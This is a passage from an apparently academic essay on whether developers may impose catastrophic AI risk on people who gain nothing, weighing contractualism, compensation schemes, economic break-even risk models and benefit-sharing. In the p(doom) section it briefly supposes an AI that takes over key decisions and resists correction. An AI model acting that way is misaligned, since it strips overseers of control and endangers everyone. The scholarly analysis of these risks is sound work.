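Fletcher also wonders whether crop dusting becomes a mutual risk when half a community does it, or only when everyone does. A simple answer is that the risk stays one-sided for anyone who doesn't take part. If so, the claim of countries without AI programmes would not weaken as more countries started their own.

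### One-sided risks that seem permissible

Most people think it is fine for ambulances to exceed the speed limit. If fairness required every risk to be mutual, ambulances would have to obey it, and more patients would die. Keating accepts that emergency vehicles may impose greater risks because their journeys are especially important.

The example is a problem only for someone who thinks that all one-sided risks are wrong. Fletcher and Keating both allow some one-sided risks, but they differ from a pure cost-benefit view about what the people exposed are owed. An ambulance driver who hits a careful pedestrian may have been right to hurry, but the ambulance's operator can still owe the pedestrian compensation.

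Developers sometimes justify the risks they impose the way we justify an ambulance's speeding, saying their work is urgent because it will cure diseases or keep a more dangerous rival from developing the technology first. But an ambulance will come for a pedestrian as readily as for a driver, and anyone might need one. Its speed endangers only the people near its route, and the public sets the rules it must follow. The comparison would be closer if the farmer could count on getting the new medicines and had some say over how fast the developers worked.

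## Could the people who only lose reasonably object?

Hansson's rules seem to give a veto to anyone who gains nothing from a risky activity, even a hermit who lives under a flight path. Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, such a person can object, but whether the objection succeeds depends on what other people would lose if it did. The theory matters most for net losers, people whose expected loss from an activity exceeds their expected gain. Someone who never uses AI, owns no shares and lives far from any clinic that AI might improve is probably a net loser from frontier AI.

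According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that two rules limit what counts as a reasonable objection. Under the individualist restriction, an objection must be based on what a principle would do to a single person, so a group can't add up its members' complaints. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

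Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a television worker who is suffering painful electric shocks after an accident. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No viewer's loss would be comparable to Jones's suffering, so the viewers can't reasonably object to the rescue, however many there are.

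Contractualists ask what anyone in a given position would have reason to object to, whether or not they actually object. A farmer who has never heard of frontier AI therefore has the same complaint as a farmer in the same position who campaigns against it.

The philosopher Johann Frick describes some risks as "competitive at the ex ante stage", meaning that people's interests conflict before anyone knows who will suffer harm. In the simplest cases, one group gets all the benefit and another gets only the risk. Endörfer concentrates on these cases. He concedes that they look simpler than real life, but argues that many real activities have separate groups of expected winners and losers. The groups are less separate in frontier AI, because many of the people exposed to its risks also benefit from it.

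### Before the harm or after it

Endörfer's main example is air travel. Suppose some people fly, while others never fly but live under a flight path. Parts occasionally fall from aircraft, and sooner or later one will injure somebody on the ground.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare the complaints of passengers and people on the ground. In the ex ante version, they compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. Each person on the ground can complain only of a tiny chance of injury, while each passenger would certainly lose the benefits of flying if it were banned, so air travel is permissible. In the ex post version, they compare how things are likely to turn out for people. Somebody on the ground, though nobody knows who, will almost certainly be severely injured. That person's complaint is about the whole injury, which is worse than not being able to fly,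 so air travel without compensation is wrong.

Suikkanen (2019) shows in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante and ex post versions each have trouble with some cases. Suppose one of a hundred labourers is certain to step on a hidden mine unless you remove it, and removing it would give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Ex ante, each labourer faces only a 1 per cent chance of the injury, so each complaint is a tenth as strong as yours and you may leave the mine in place. That seems wrong, because one labourer is certain to be injured.

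*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) describes a case that is difficult for the ex post version. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, but about 1,000 children would die. Ex post, a dead child has a greater complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so doctors should choose the first vaccine. Many parents would surely prefer the second for their own child. Scanlon began with the ex post version but had come to favour the ex ante one by 2013.

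The vaccine case gives less support to the ex ante version when interests conflict. Every child gets both the benefit and the risk, so it makes sense to ask which vaccine is better for each child. Endörfer points out that air travel can't be divided into separate gambles of this kind. Someone who never flies has no reason of their own to accept the risk of falling debris, and the ex ante argument for exposing them depends on that risk being very small.

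### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path. Debris from a plane hits him in his field, and he loses his left arm. Endörfer supposes that ten million people live in Jeb's position without benefiting from air travel, and that each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. About ten of them would be expected to be injured, and the chance of at least one injury would be more than 99.99 per cent.

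A society could ban air travel, permit it without compensation, or permit it and compensate people like Jeb. Both versions of contractualism favour compensation over none if it costs other people little. The ex ante version favours it because it improves the prospects of everyone under the flight path, and the ex post version because it reduces the loss of the people hit by debris. If the payment fully makes up for their injuries, the ex post version no longer supports a ban, because the strongest complaint would then come from the passengers whom a ban would stop from flying.

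Yunmeng Cai defends a compensation principle of this kind in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022). People may impose a risk only if its victims are guaranteed compensation that reasonably reduces their harm. Cai starts by observing that many common risks are by-products of how a society has chosen to arrange its institutions. Even with compensation, Cai thinks the people exposed can reasonably reject a risk if a lower level of it would bring a similar benefit. A charitable pledge that the donors can revoke, like the one Anthropic's founders have made, would not meet the requirement of a guarantee.

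Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of Jeb's arm. Airlines could pay that sum to each person hit by debris. Or they could pay everyone under a flight path $0.50 in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of injury, and nothing afterwards. Either scheme would cost about $5 million in total.

Endörfer objects that the ex ante version gives nobody a reason to insist on the $500,000. To someone who cares only about expected value, $0.50 in advance is as good as the promise of $500,000, and $1 in advance is better. The airlines could then tell Jeb, as he lay injured in his field, that they had already paid him in full. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. The ex post version avoids it, because Jeb's complaint is about losing an arm, and $0.50 does almost nothing to reduce that complaint.

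### Replies to the callousness objection

Defenders of the ex ante version could answer that people have a duty to help Jeb whatever the airlines owe him. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, makes it wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Endörfer thinks this reply fails whether the duty is generous or limited. If it gives Jeb the equivalent of $500,000, air travel becomes permissible under the ex post version too, and the ex ante version loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If it covers only a trip to the emergency room, leaving him there without further help is still callous.

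The generous duty is less of a problem than Endörfer suggests, since Jeb would get his money. Its weakness is that it falls on anyone who can help at low cost, not particularly on the people who profit from flying. If a duty of aid were the only protection for victims of AI accidents, taxpayers could end up paying while developers kept the gains.

Cai gives a different reply. Guaranteed compensation reduces the fear of everyone at risk, so people might reject the $0.50 because they dread becoming an uncompensated victim. Endörfer answers that a one-in-a-million risk is too small to cause much dread, and that airlines could add a little to the advance payment to make up for it. This answer depends on the risk being tiny, so it is much weaker for a danger with a probability of several per cent.

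People are also often risk-averse, and might prefer a large payment after a disaster to a small one now. Endörfer replies that they would prefer the advance payment if it were big enough, such as $10,000. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, compared with $5 million for paying only the victims, so the people funding the scheme might object. Endörfer answers that under the individualist restriction, each contributor's share matters, not the total. He adds that paying victims could cost more than paying everyone in advance if there were more victims than expected.

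His answer is unconvincing with these figures. If 100 million passengers shared the cost, each would pay $1,000 instead of 5 cents. But few people would demand $10,000 to accept a one-in-a-million risk, and an advance payment of $2 would cost each passenger only 20 cents. So Endörfer is probably right about tiny risks, but less clearly right about large ones.

Airlines could also make both payments, giving Jeb $500,000.50. A risk-neutral person would be just as happy with $1 in advance and nothing later, so the ex ante version still gives no reason to insist on the larger sum.

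Some philosophers argue that people should be liable for imposing risks of harm rather than for the harm itself. Handfield and Pisciotta, for example, defend David McCarthy's suggestion that the law reflects such a norm. If people who impose risks owed nothing more, Jeb would be owed only $0.50. But for AI, this norm has the advantage that a developer would owe something for exposing people to a possible catastrophe even if it never happened.

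### When everyone dies or nobody does

Endörfer's argument for the ex post version relies on there being a foreseeable victim. He counts a harm as foreseeable if the probability that at least one person will suffer it is near one. Injuries under the flight path meet this condition, but an AI catastrophe may not.

Steuwer compares three ways of averting a disaster. Each gives every one of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of death. In "Wheel", a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one person. In "Guns", a separate gun points at each person and has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. In "Gas", a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone. The last row of the table adds an AI system with a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth.

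| Case | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63% |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |
| AI system | 1 in 20 | 400 million | 5% |

The AI system has by far the most expected deaths, but the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. No victim is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, so his argument for a ban doesn't apply. He allows that ex post contractualists might discount complaints below his threshold, but leaves open how.

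The 5 per cent is only an illustration. For comparison, many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives an AI example with the same structure. A philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or pay for research that halves a country's one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe, which would kill all 100 million inhabitants. The research saves 50 lives on average, but in every possible outcome either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. Each inhabitant can therefore complain only about a tiny change in their chance of death, ex post as well as ex ante, and the patients' complaints are far stronger. If the inhabitants' risks were independent, the philanthropist could reasonably expect the research to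 save about 50 people, and the ex post version could favour it.

Curran's case is about whom to help, while developers have more to justify because they create the danger. But the same reasoning about complaints applies to them. When everyone would live or die together, each person's complaint is about their own chance of death, whether contractualists compare prospects or outcomes. Both versions of contractualism therefore give the same answer, which depends on how large that chance is.

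A 5 per cent chance of death is large enough to support a serious complaint. Under Curran's test, a lesser complaint is relevant to a greater one if a person may refuse to bear the lesser burden to save someone else from the greater one. A passer-by can't refuse to cross a slightly dangerous road to save a choking child, so a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a large one. But nobody has to run a 5 per cent risk of death so that a stranger can keep using a chatbot or keep a fortune. If those were all that other people stood to lose, net losers could reasonably object under either version.

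The answer may change if AI would save lives. Suppose a patient will certainly die without a treatment that only the new system can find, and the system offers a 30 per cent chance of a cure. Allowing for the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a ban would deprive the patient of a 28.5 per cent chance of living. Permitting the system would expose someone who gains nothing from it to only a 5 per cent chance of death. Under a strict individualist restriction, that one patient's complaint would outweigh those of billions of people who each face that 5 per cent chance, so the rule that protected Jones from the football viewers would leave almost everyone unprotected here.

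Curran describes theories that avoid this by letting complaints add up when they are close enough in strength. On these theories, saving ten people from quadriplegia can take priority over saving one from death. A 5 per cent chance of death seems close enough to a 28.5 per cent chance for the numbers to count, since most people would think it permissible to refuse to take on the smaller risk even if doing so would spare a stranger the larger one. Even if complaints don't add up, the patient could reasonably object only to a ban. Cai's requirement would still oblige developers to take any precaution that lowered the risk and kept the treatment available.

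At much lower probabilities, the theory permits too much. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, but each person's complaint is about as weak as Jeb's was before the accident. The ex post version could permit an AI system that carried this risk, yet it would prohibit a flight path expected to kill ten people if the passengers gained only convenience. Steuwer treats this kind of result as a serious problem for the ex post version, whose defenders would want to treat equal expected losses alike. The ex ante version avoids this inconsistency, but only because it would permit the flight path too.

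One possible improvement is to count living under a risk as a burden in itself. Suikkanen proposes letting people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have had to live under. Cai (2023) argues similarly in *Risk and justice* that exposing people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy. Counting risk this way would give the people exposed to AI a complaint even if no catastrophe happened, though it doesn't settle how strong that complaint would be if the risk was very small.

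Nobody could keep Cai's guarantee after human extinction. If a missing guarantee always made a risk impermissible, driving would be impermissible too, since money can't compensate people killed in crashes. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* offers a more workable position, similar to Keating's, that society has a collective responsibility to regulate irreversible risks fairly in advance.

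### Disasters with foreseeable victims

Many harms from AI would strike people separately, as falling debris does. Suppose criminals use a widely available model to steal people's savings, and each of 50 million people who gain nothing from the model has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100,000. About 50 of them will be robbed. Under the ex ante version, the developer could pay everyone 10 cents in advance and owe the victims nothing more. Under the ex post version, the developer would have to repay the victims' losses, and the model would be permissible if it did.

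The ex post version is stricter if the 50 victims die, for example because a cyberattack shuts down their hospital. No payment could make up for that, so the model would be impermissible if its users gained only convenience. Endörfer allows activities that foreseeably kill some people if a ban would leave more people to die. The same model could therefore be permissible if it helped doctors save 200 patients who would otherwise die. Not all contractualists accept using numbers to break a tie between equal complaints. The ex ante version would probably permit the model in both cases, because each person's risk is only one in a million.

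A disaster smaller than extinction can still lack a foreseeable victim. An engineered pandemic with a 5 per cent chance of killing ten million people has 500,000 expected deaths, but a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody. Endörfer's condition separates many independent accidents from a single shared disaster of any size.

The result can also depend on who makes the decision, even when each person's risk stays the same. Steuwer imagines a chemical that would clean California's water but give each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state government decides, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody in the state will die, which may be enough for the ex post version to forbid the chemical. If each county decides separately, the chance of a death in Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, is slightly over 1 per cent, and the chemical may be permissible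 there and in every other county of that size.

Developers could benefit from the same quirk by judging each release separately. If a hundred releases each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a lethal accident, no single release would have a foreseeable victim, but the chance of at least one such accident would be about 63 per cent. A regulator who applied the ex post version would therefore need to consider the whole series, and preferably rival companies' releases as well.

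Compensation doesn't make everything permissible, even for harms that money can repair. Endörfer imagines a rule that would let people point a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and pay for the injury. People could reasonably reject that rule because of how it treats them, even if the payment fully made up for the wound. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning against compensation becoming "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". People who had no say in the development of AI could make a similar complaint against a developer that paid all its victims in full.

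Cost matters too, because the people who would have to pay compensation can also object. If a foreseeable harm would be extremely expensive to compensate, Endörfer thinks the ex post version will usually favour a ban. By this reasoning, a developer that was almost certain to harm people and couldn't afford to compensate them would have to prevent the harm or give up the activity.

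## How much benefit would make the risk worth taking for each person?

Contractualists compare what different people stand to lose. Some economists instead ask how large a risk of extinction a person would accept in return for what AI might give them. Their answer is a break-even risk, above which the person would do better without AI. Published estimates range from about one in 100,000 to nearly 100 per cent. Most of the variation comes from assumptions about how much extra money is worth to people who already have plenty and whether AI would lengthen people's lives.

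### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of running it also brings a small chance that it kills everybody. Society can stop at any time and keep the gains. It should carry on as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American. The estimate starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum that people together pay to prevent one expected death, which economists infer from small trade-offs between money and danger. In the United States it is about 10 million dollars. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, that makes 250,000 dollars a year,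 or roughly six times average consumption of 40,000.

If δ is 1 per cent, each person's loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6 per cent of their consumption and their gain is 10 per cent, so society should continue. If δ is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, so society should never start.

When to stop depends on how v changes as people get richer. It rises with consumption, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person (falling marginal utility) and a more comfortable life is a greater loss. How fast v rises depends on a person's risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount. On Jones's figures, a year of life worth 6 units of utility today could then never be worth more than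 7.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at which society should stop | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The table assumes a 1 per cent yearly risk. Many economists consider values of γ above 1 more realistic, and Jones finds some of the results unappealing when γ is 1.

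Jones points out that rich and poor people should feel very differently about the gamble. The next table applies the formula to people at various levels of consumption and gives the highest yearly risk at which 10 per cent growth is still worthwhile for each.

| Consumption compared with the US average | Value of a year of life (γ = 2) | Highest acceptable yearly risk (γ = 2) | Highest acceptable yearly risk (γ = 1) |
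|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 6 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Twice | 13 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Ten times | 69 | 0.14% | 1.2% |

If γ is 2, a person on half the average would accept five times as much risk as a person on twice the average. A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent would therefore be rational for the average American, too high for someone richer, and well worth taking for someone poorer.

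But the table also assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10 per cent. If the poorer person's consumption grew by only 1 per cent because the gains went elsewhere, their highest acceptable risk would fall from 4 to 0.4 per cent, half the limit for the person on twice the average. Poor people have the most to gain from AI if they get a full share of the growth, but little reason to accept any risk if they don't. A calculation for the average person gives the same result in both cases.

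### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones considers a one-off risk of extinction that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 per cent growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
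|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of being alive only from 6 to 7, so someone whose income would otherwise never change should accept a risk of up to one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. Extinction and ordinary death both take years of life from people, so a cut in one can directly offset an increase in the other. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Given how Jones discounts the future, that makes the years ahead worth a third more. This is enough to justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction, even if nobody became richer.

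Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would disagree, as Jones acknowledges, and would accept less risk. A parent might risk their own life for the chance of a longer one but refuse to take the same risk with their children's lives as well.

### How low could the acceptable risk be?

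"P(doom)" is a slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away people's control over their future. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build it up from four probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance that AI able to do every paid task better than people arrives at all, and p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. If it does, p3 is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. Otherwise, p4 is the chance that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. Together they give

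p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If each is 50 per cent, p(doom) is about 19 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner think only an AI takeover would make growth explode, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They compare a safe world growing at 1.75 per cent a year with an AI-run world growing at 30 per cent. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3 per cent yearly discount on the future, they find that society should build such an AI only under strict conditions.

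| How extinction might come about | When society should still build the AI |
|---|---|
| It is certain to happen at some later date | If that is at least 196 years after the takeover |
| A one-off risk at the takeover | If the risk is below 0.28% |
| An AI that resists correction causes it after 50 years | If the chance of such an AI is below 1.2%, given a 0.003% risk at the takeover |
| A risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | Never |

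The 0.28 per cent figure is very sensitive to risk aversion. It becomes 45 per cent at a risk aversion of 1 and about one in 87,000 at 2.

It is also far below Jones's figures, for two reasons. Growiec and Prettner consider whether AI might prevent other causes of extinction, such as pandemics, but their calculations leave out cures for ordinary disease, which made the biggest difference in Jones's model. They also measure well-being from a bare subsistence level, and their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. On this scale people already have more than 99 per cent of the well-being that money can bring, so faster growth would add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 9 per cent.

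The 0.28 per cent figure therefore looks much lower than the risk people would accept. But even 9 per cent is below the estimates that Amodei and some other leaders of AI companies have given of the danger.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians and company heads to decide whether to take the risk, and think their careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Society could then take risks that most people would refuse. Jones's formula suggests that very rich founders should be the most cautious, but it counts only consumption, and founders may also want influence or a place in history.

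### The old, the sick and the young

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery for a patient who would otherwise soon die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously. On average people have about 40 years left. If AI led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch that carried a risk x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if

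(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people would choose by life expectancy alone. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. He considers only people now alive, not future generations, and doesn't treat the results as policy advice.

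Even when launching immediately is better than never launching, waiting may be better still. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best launch date for someone depends on how long they can expect to live without a launch. In the next table, the figures for people who can expect to live another 40 years without one come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the others use its formulas for shorter and longer life expectancies. The last two columns assume a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch.

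| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk for 20 extra years | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 25% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, someone with 60 years left would do best to wait four years, when the risk would have fallen to about 13 per cent. Someone with ten years left has about a one in three chance of dying during that wait. An immediate launch would expose the younger person to more risk than they would choose, but a delay could deprive the older person of their only chance of a cure. No launch date is best for both, and launching after eight months, which is best for the average person, is not best for either of them.

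Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of fairness do, favours an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait. He rejects the objection that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so the young have more to lose from an early launch. Old age seems to have little to offer partly because it brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent or cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

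The argument is strong for old and sick people who would actually get the treatment. It is much less certain who would get it, and Bostrom leaves out most questions about how people and countries would share the gains. The farmer, for example, has 40 years left and lives far from any clinic. If the farmer had only a one in ten chance of receiving a treatment that added 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 33 per cent to under 5 per cent, and if the treatment never arrived, it would be zero. A wealthy 80-year-old near a good hospital has much better reason to want an early launch than a poor 80-year-old without a doctor, though Bostrom's argument gives special weight to the poor.

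Many people also care about more than their own remaining years. In *Full speed ahead!*, the philosopher and mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out concern for future generations. Bostrom agrees that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than they would if they considered only their own health. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

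### Households with no stake in AI

AI could also leave people worse off without killing anyone. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines households that live mainly on wages and can't buy the AI assets they would need to protect themselves, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that don't exist yet. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, had AI agents write most of the paper. Chen warns in the preface that the result about households blocking AI holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk, so the example below concerns only money.

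Chen finds that typical households would permanently give up 1 per cent of their consumption to prevent a sudden leap in AI, even though the leap would raise their consumption by more than 70 per cent on average. In this scenario, the group these households belong to starts with 70 per cent of all consumption, and the leap raises total consumption by half. The group has a 70 per cent chance of ending up with all of the total, which would more than double its consumption, and a 30 per cent chance of its share halving, which would cut its consumption by a quarter. Total consumption rises either way, so the winners could compensate the losers, and the leap passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

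This result depends on a risk aversion of 10, which is very high. With the values of 2 or 3 that Jones uses, the same households would accept the leap, and they would start to refuse at about 5. If the bad outcome were worse and cut their consumption by more than 55 per cent, even households with a risk aversion of 2 would refuse.

If Chen's households could buy a proportionate stake in all the AI companies, they would have no reason to refuse, because their consumption would rise by half in either case. Anthropic's listing gave the public only a small stake in one of these companies.

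Governments could instead tax the owners after the leap and pay the money to everyone else. In Chen's most extreme example, total consumption grows tenfold but the households' share falls to a twentieth of its earlier level, so their consumption halves. A 30 per cent tax on the owners would leave the households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if 27 per cent of the money were wasted. If total consumption grew by only half, as in the first example, the same tax would leave them 5 per cent better off than before the leap. Transfers can therefore easily make AI worth accepting if growth is explosive, but only barely if it is modest.

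The households would have to trust that promise before the leap happened. In the extreme example, the owners would account for more than 96 per cent of all consumption by the time the tax came due, and they would probably have the political influence to resist it. The tax would not help people in other countries unless governments agreed to share the revenue.

### Accepting the same risk again and again

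In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then deciding whether OpenAI should release a model called GPT-5. A new AI model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill far more people, and they don't get the choice that the driver gave the passengers.

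The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He calls this number their "Faust parameter", and his own is 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't give a number, but warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. A company that accepted a 2 per cent risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals. After 35 such releases, humanity's chance of having survived them all would be about 49 per cent.

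This calculation assumes that each release adds a separate risk of 2 per cent. Real releases would probably add less, since many models resemble earlier ones that caused no catastrophe. But the principle is sound. If 2 per cent is the limit for AI development as a whole and companies expect to release 35 models, each model can add only about 0.06 per cent. Somebody would also have to divide the 2 per cent among competing companies, none of which has a reason to leave any of it to the others.

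Jones's formula gives another reason not to reuse the same risk limit. As successful models make people richer, further growth is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so the risk they should accept from the next model falls. A limit that was reasonable for the first release could be too high by the tenth, unless the later models offered something more valuable than money, such as much longer lives.

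Häggström thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, but doesn't ask for a universal veto. Such a vote would give the farmer a say, but it wouldn't make the gamble a good one for the farmer, because a majority who expected to receive the medicine and the money could outvote those who didn't.

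## Can a share of the benefits justify exposing people to the risk?

A vote would not help the farmer if the majority kept the gains for themselves, but a promise to share the gains with everyone might. People who call for benefit-sharing don't always make clear what they think it achieves. Some think it is necessary, so that exposing people to a risk is wrong unless they get something in return, and may be wrong even then. Others think it is sufficient, so that a large enough share makes the exposure permissible even if nobody asked the people exposed. A more modest view is that sharing only makes the wrong less serious, so a developer who endangers people and shares the gains still behaves badly, but less badly than one who keeps everything.

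A government that thought sharing the benefits was enough to justify the risk could approve a dangerous system as soon as the payments were in place. If it thought sharing was necessary but not enough, it would still have to examine how dangerous the system was and who had decided to take that risk.

A person can owe compensation for an act that something else justifies. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker who breaks into a stranger's cabin and ransacks it to save his life. The emergency justifies the break-in, but he still owes the owner for the damage. According to the editor John Chapman, the philosopher Loren Lomasky holds that only compensation can then restore the moral balance. A burglar who left the same sum would still have done wrong, and a penniless backpacker would still be justified in breaking in to save his life. A company that wants to launch a product has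 no such emergency, so it is reasonable to ask it to arrange compensation first, as Cai's guarantee does.

Sharing the benefits can't be necessary for every risk, or each driver would owe something to every pedestrian. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems both in requiring compensation for every infringement of the right and in exempting risks below some threshold. But a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would be above any sensible threshold.

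### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that people who share the danger should share the gains. They assume, without trying to prove it, that someone may build superintelligence this century and that the transition would put human existence at some risk. Everyone alive would bear that risk, whether or not they took part or agreed. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Because she would share the danger, they hold that fairness requires her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". They conclude that anyone who cares about fairness should want AI development to provide reasonable compensation or benefits to everyone it puts at risk.

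From this they derive a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the chance of harm, especially where nobody could fully compensate them for the harm itself because they would be dead or the company would run out of money. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the harms they risk to outsiders, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to outsiders, could discourage useful innovation and produce worse incentives than doing neither. The developer that kept 5 per cent of the gains but paid for all the losses had this problem.

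Their conclusion is weaker than the example suggests. They ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people who start from many different values, and they don't defend any one theory of fairness. They conclude that anyone who gives fairness some weight has a reason to favour sharing, and they list this beside reasons to favour safety, speedy progress and political stability. They don't claim that a share makes the risk permissible, or that development without sharing is forbidden. They also leave the size of the share open. In the argument they refer to a "commensurate portion", which would have to grow with the danger, but their list of recommendations includes only "some share", which would not have to.

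The argument that people who share the danger should also share the gains needs more support. A pedestrian endangered by a drunk driver wants the driver to stop, and would not be satisfied with a ride home. The argument is convincing only if the activity is worth continuing for other reasons and the remaining question is how to divide its benefits. It therefore supports the view that sharing the benefits is necessary to justify the risk much better than the view that sharing them is sufficient.

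Two of their other arguments for sharing don't depend on risk and would apply even to a perfectly safe AI. First, nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and money is worth less to people who already have plenty, so most people would benefit from agreeing now to something like insurance, under which the winners pay the rest. Second, the gains might be so large that a tiny fraction would give everyone a good life. The argument from risk gives the girl a stronger complaint if she gets nothing, because the developers have put her in danger.

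### Can a benefit nobody asked for buy permission?

Nobody asked the girl whether she would take the risk in return for a share. Nozick thought that people could do something risky without consent if they committed in advance to fully compensate anyone they harmed, leaving that person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm examines why this might seem to make the harm permissible. We tend to assume that someone who is no worse off wouldn't mind and so would have agreed, as when we borrow a partner's umbrella without asking.

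Hayenhjelm replies that a preference is not consent. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate, but nobody else may cast her vote, because she is entitled to judge when she knows enough to vote. A developer who concludes that the girl would accept the gamble also decides for her, on a question that divides the experts.

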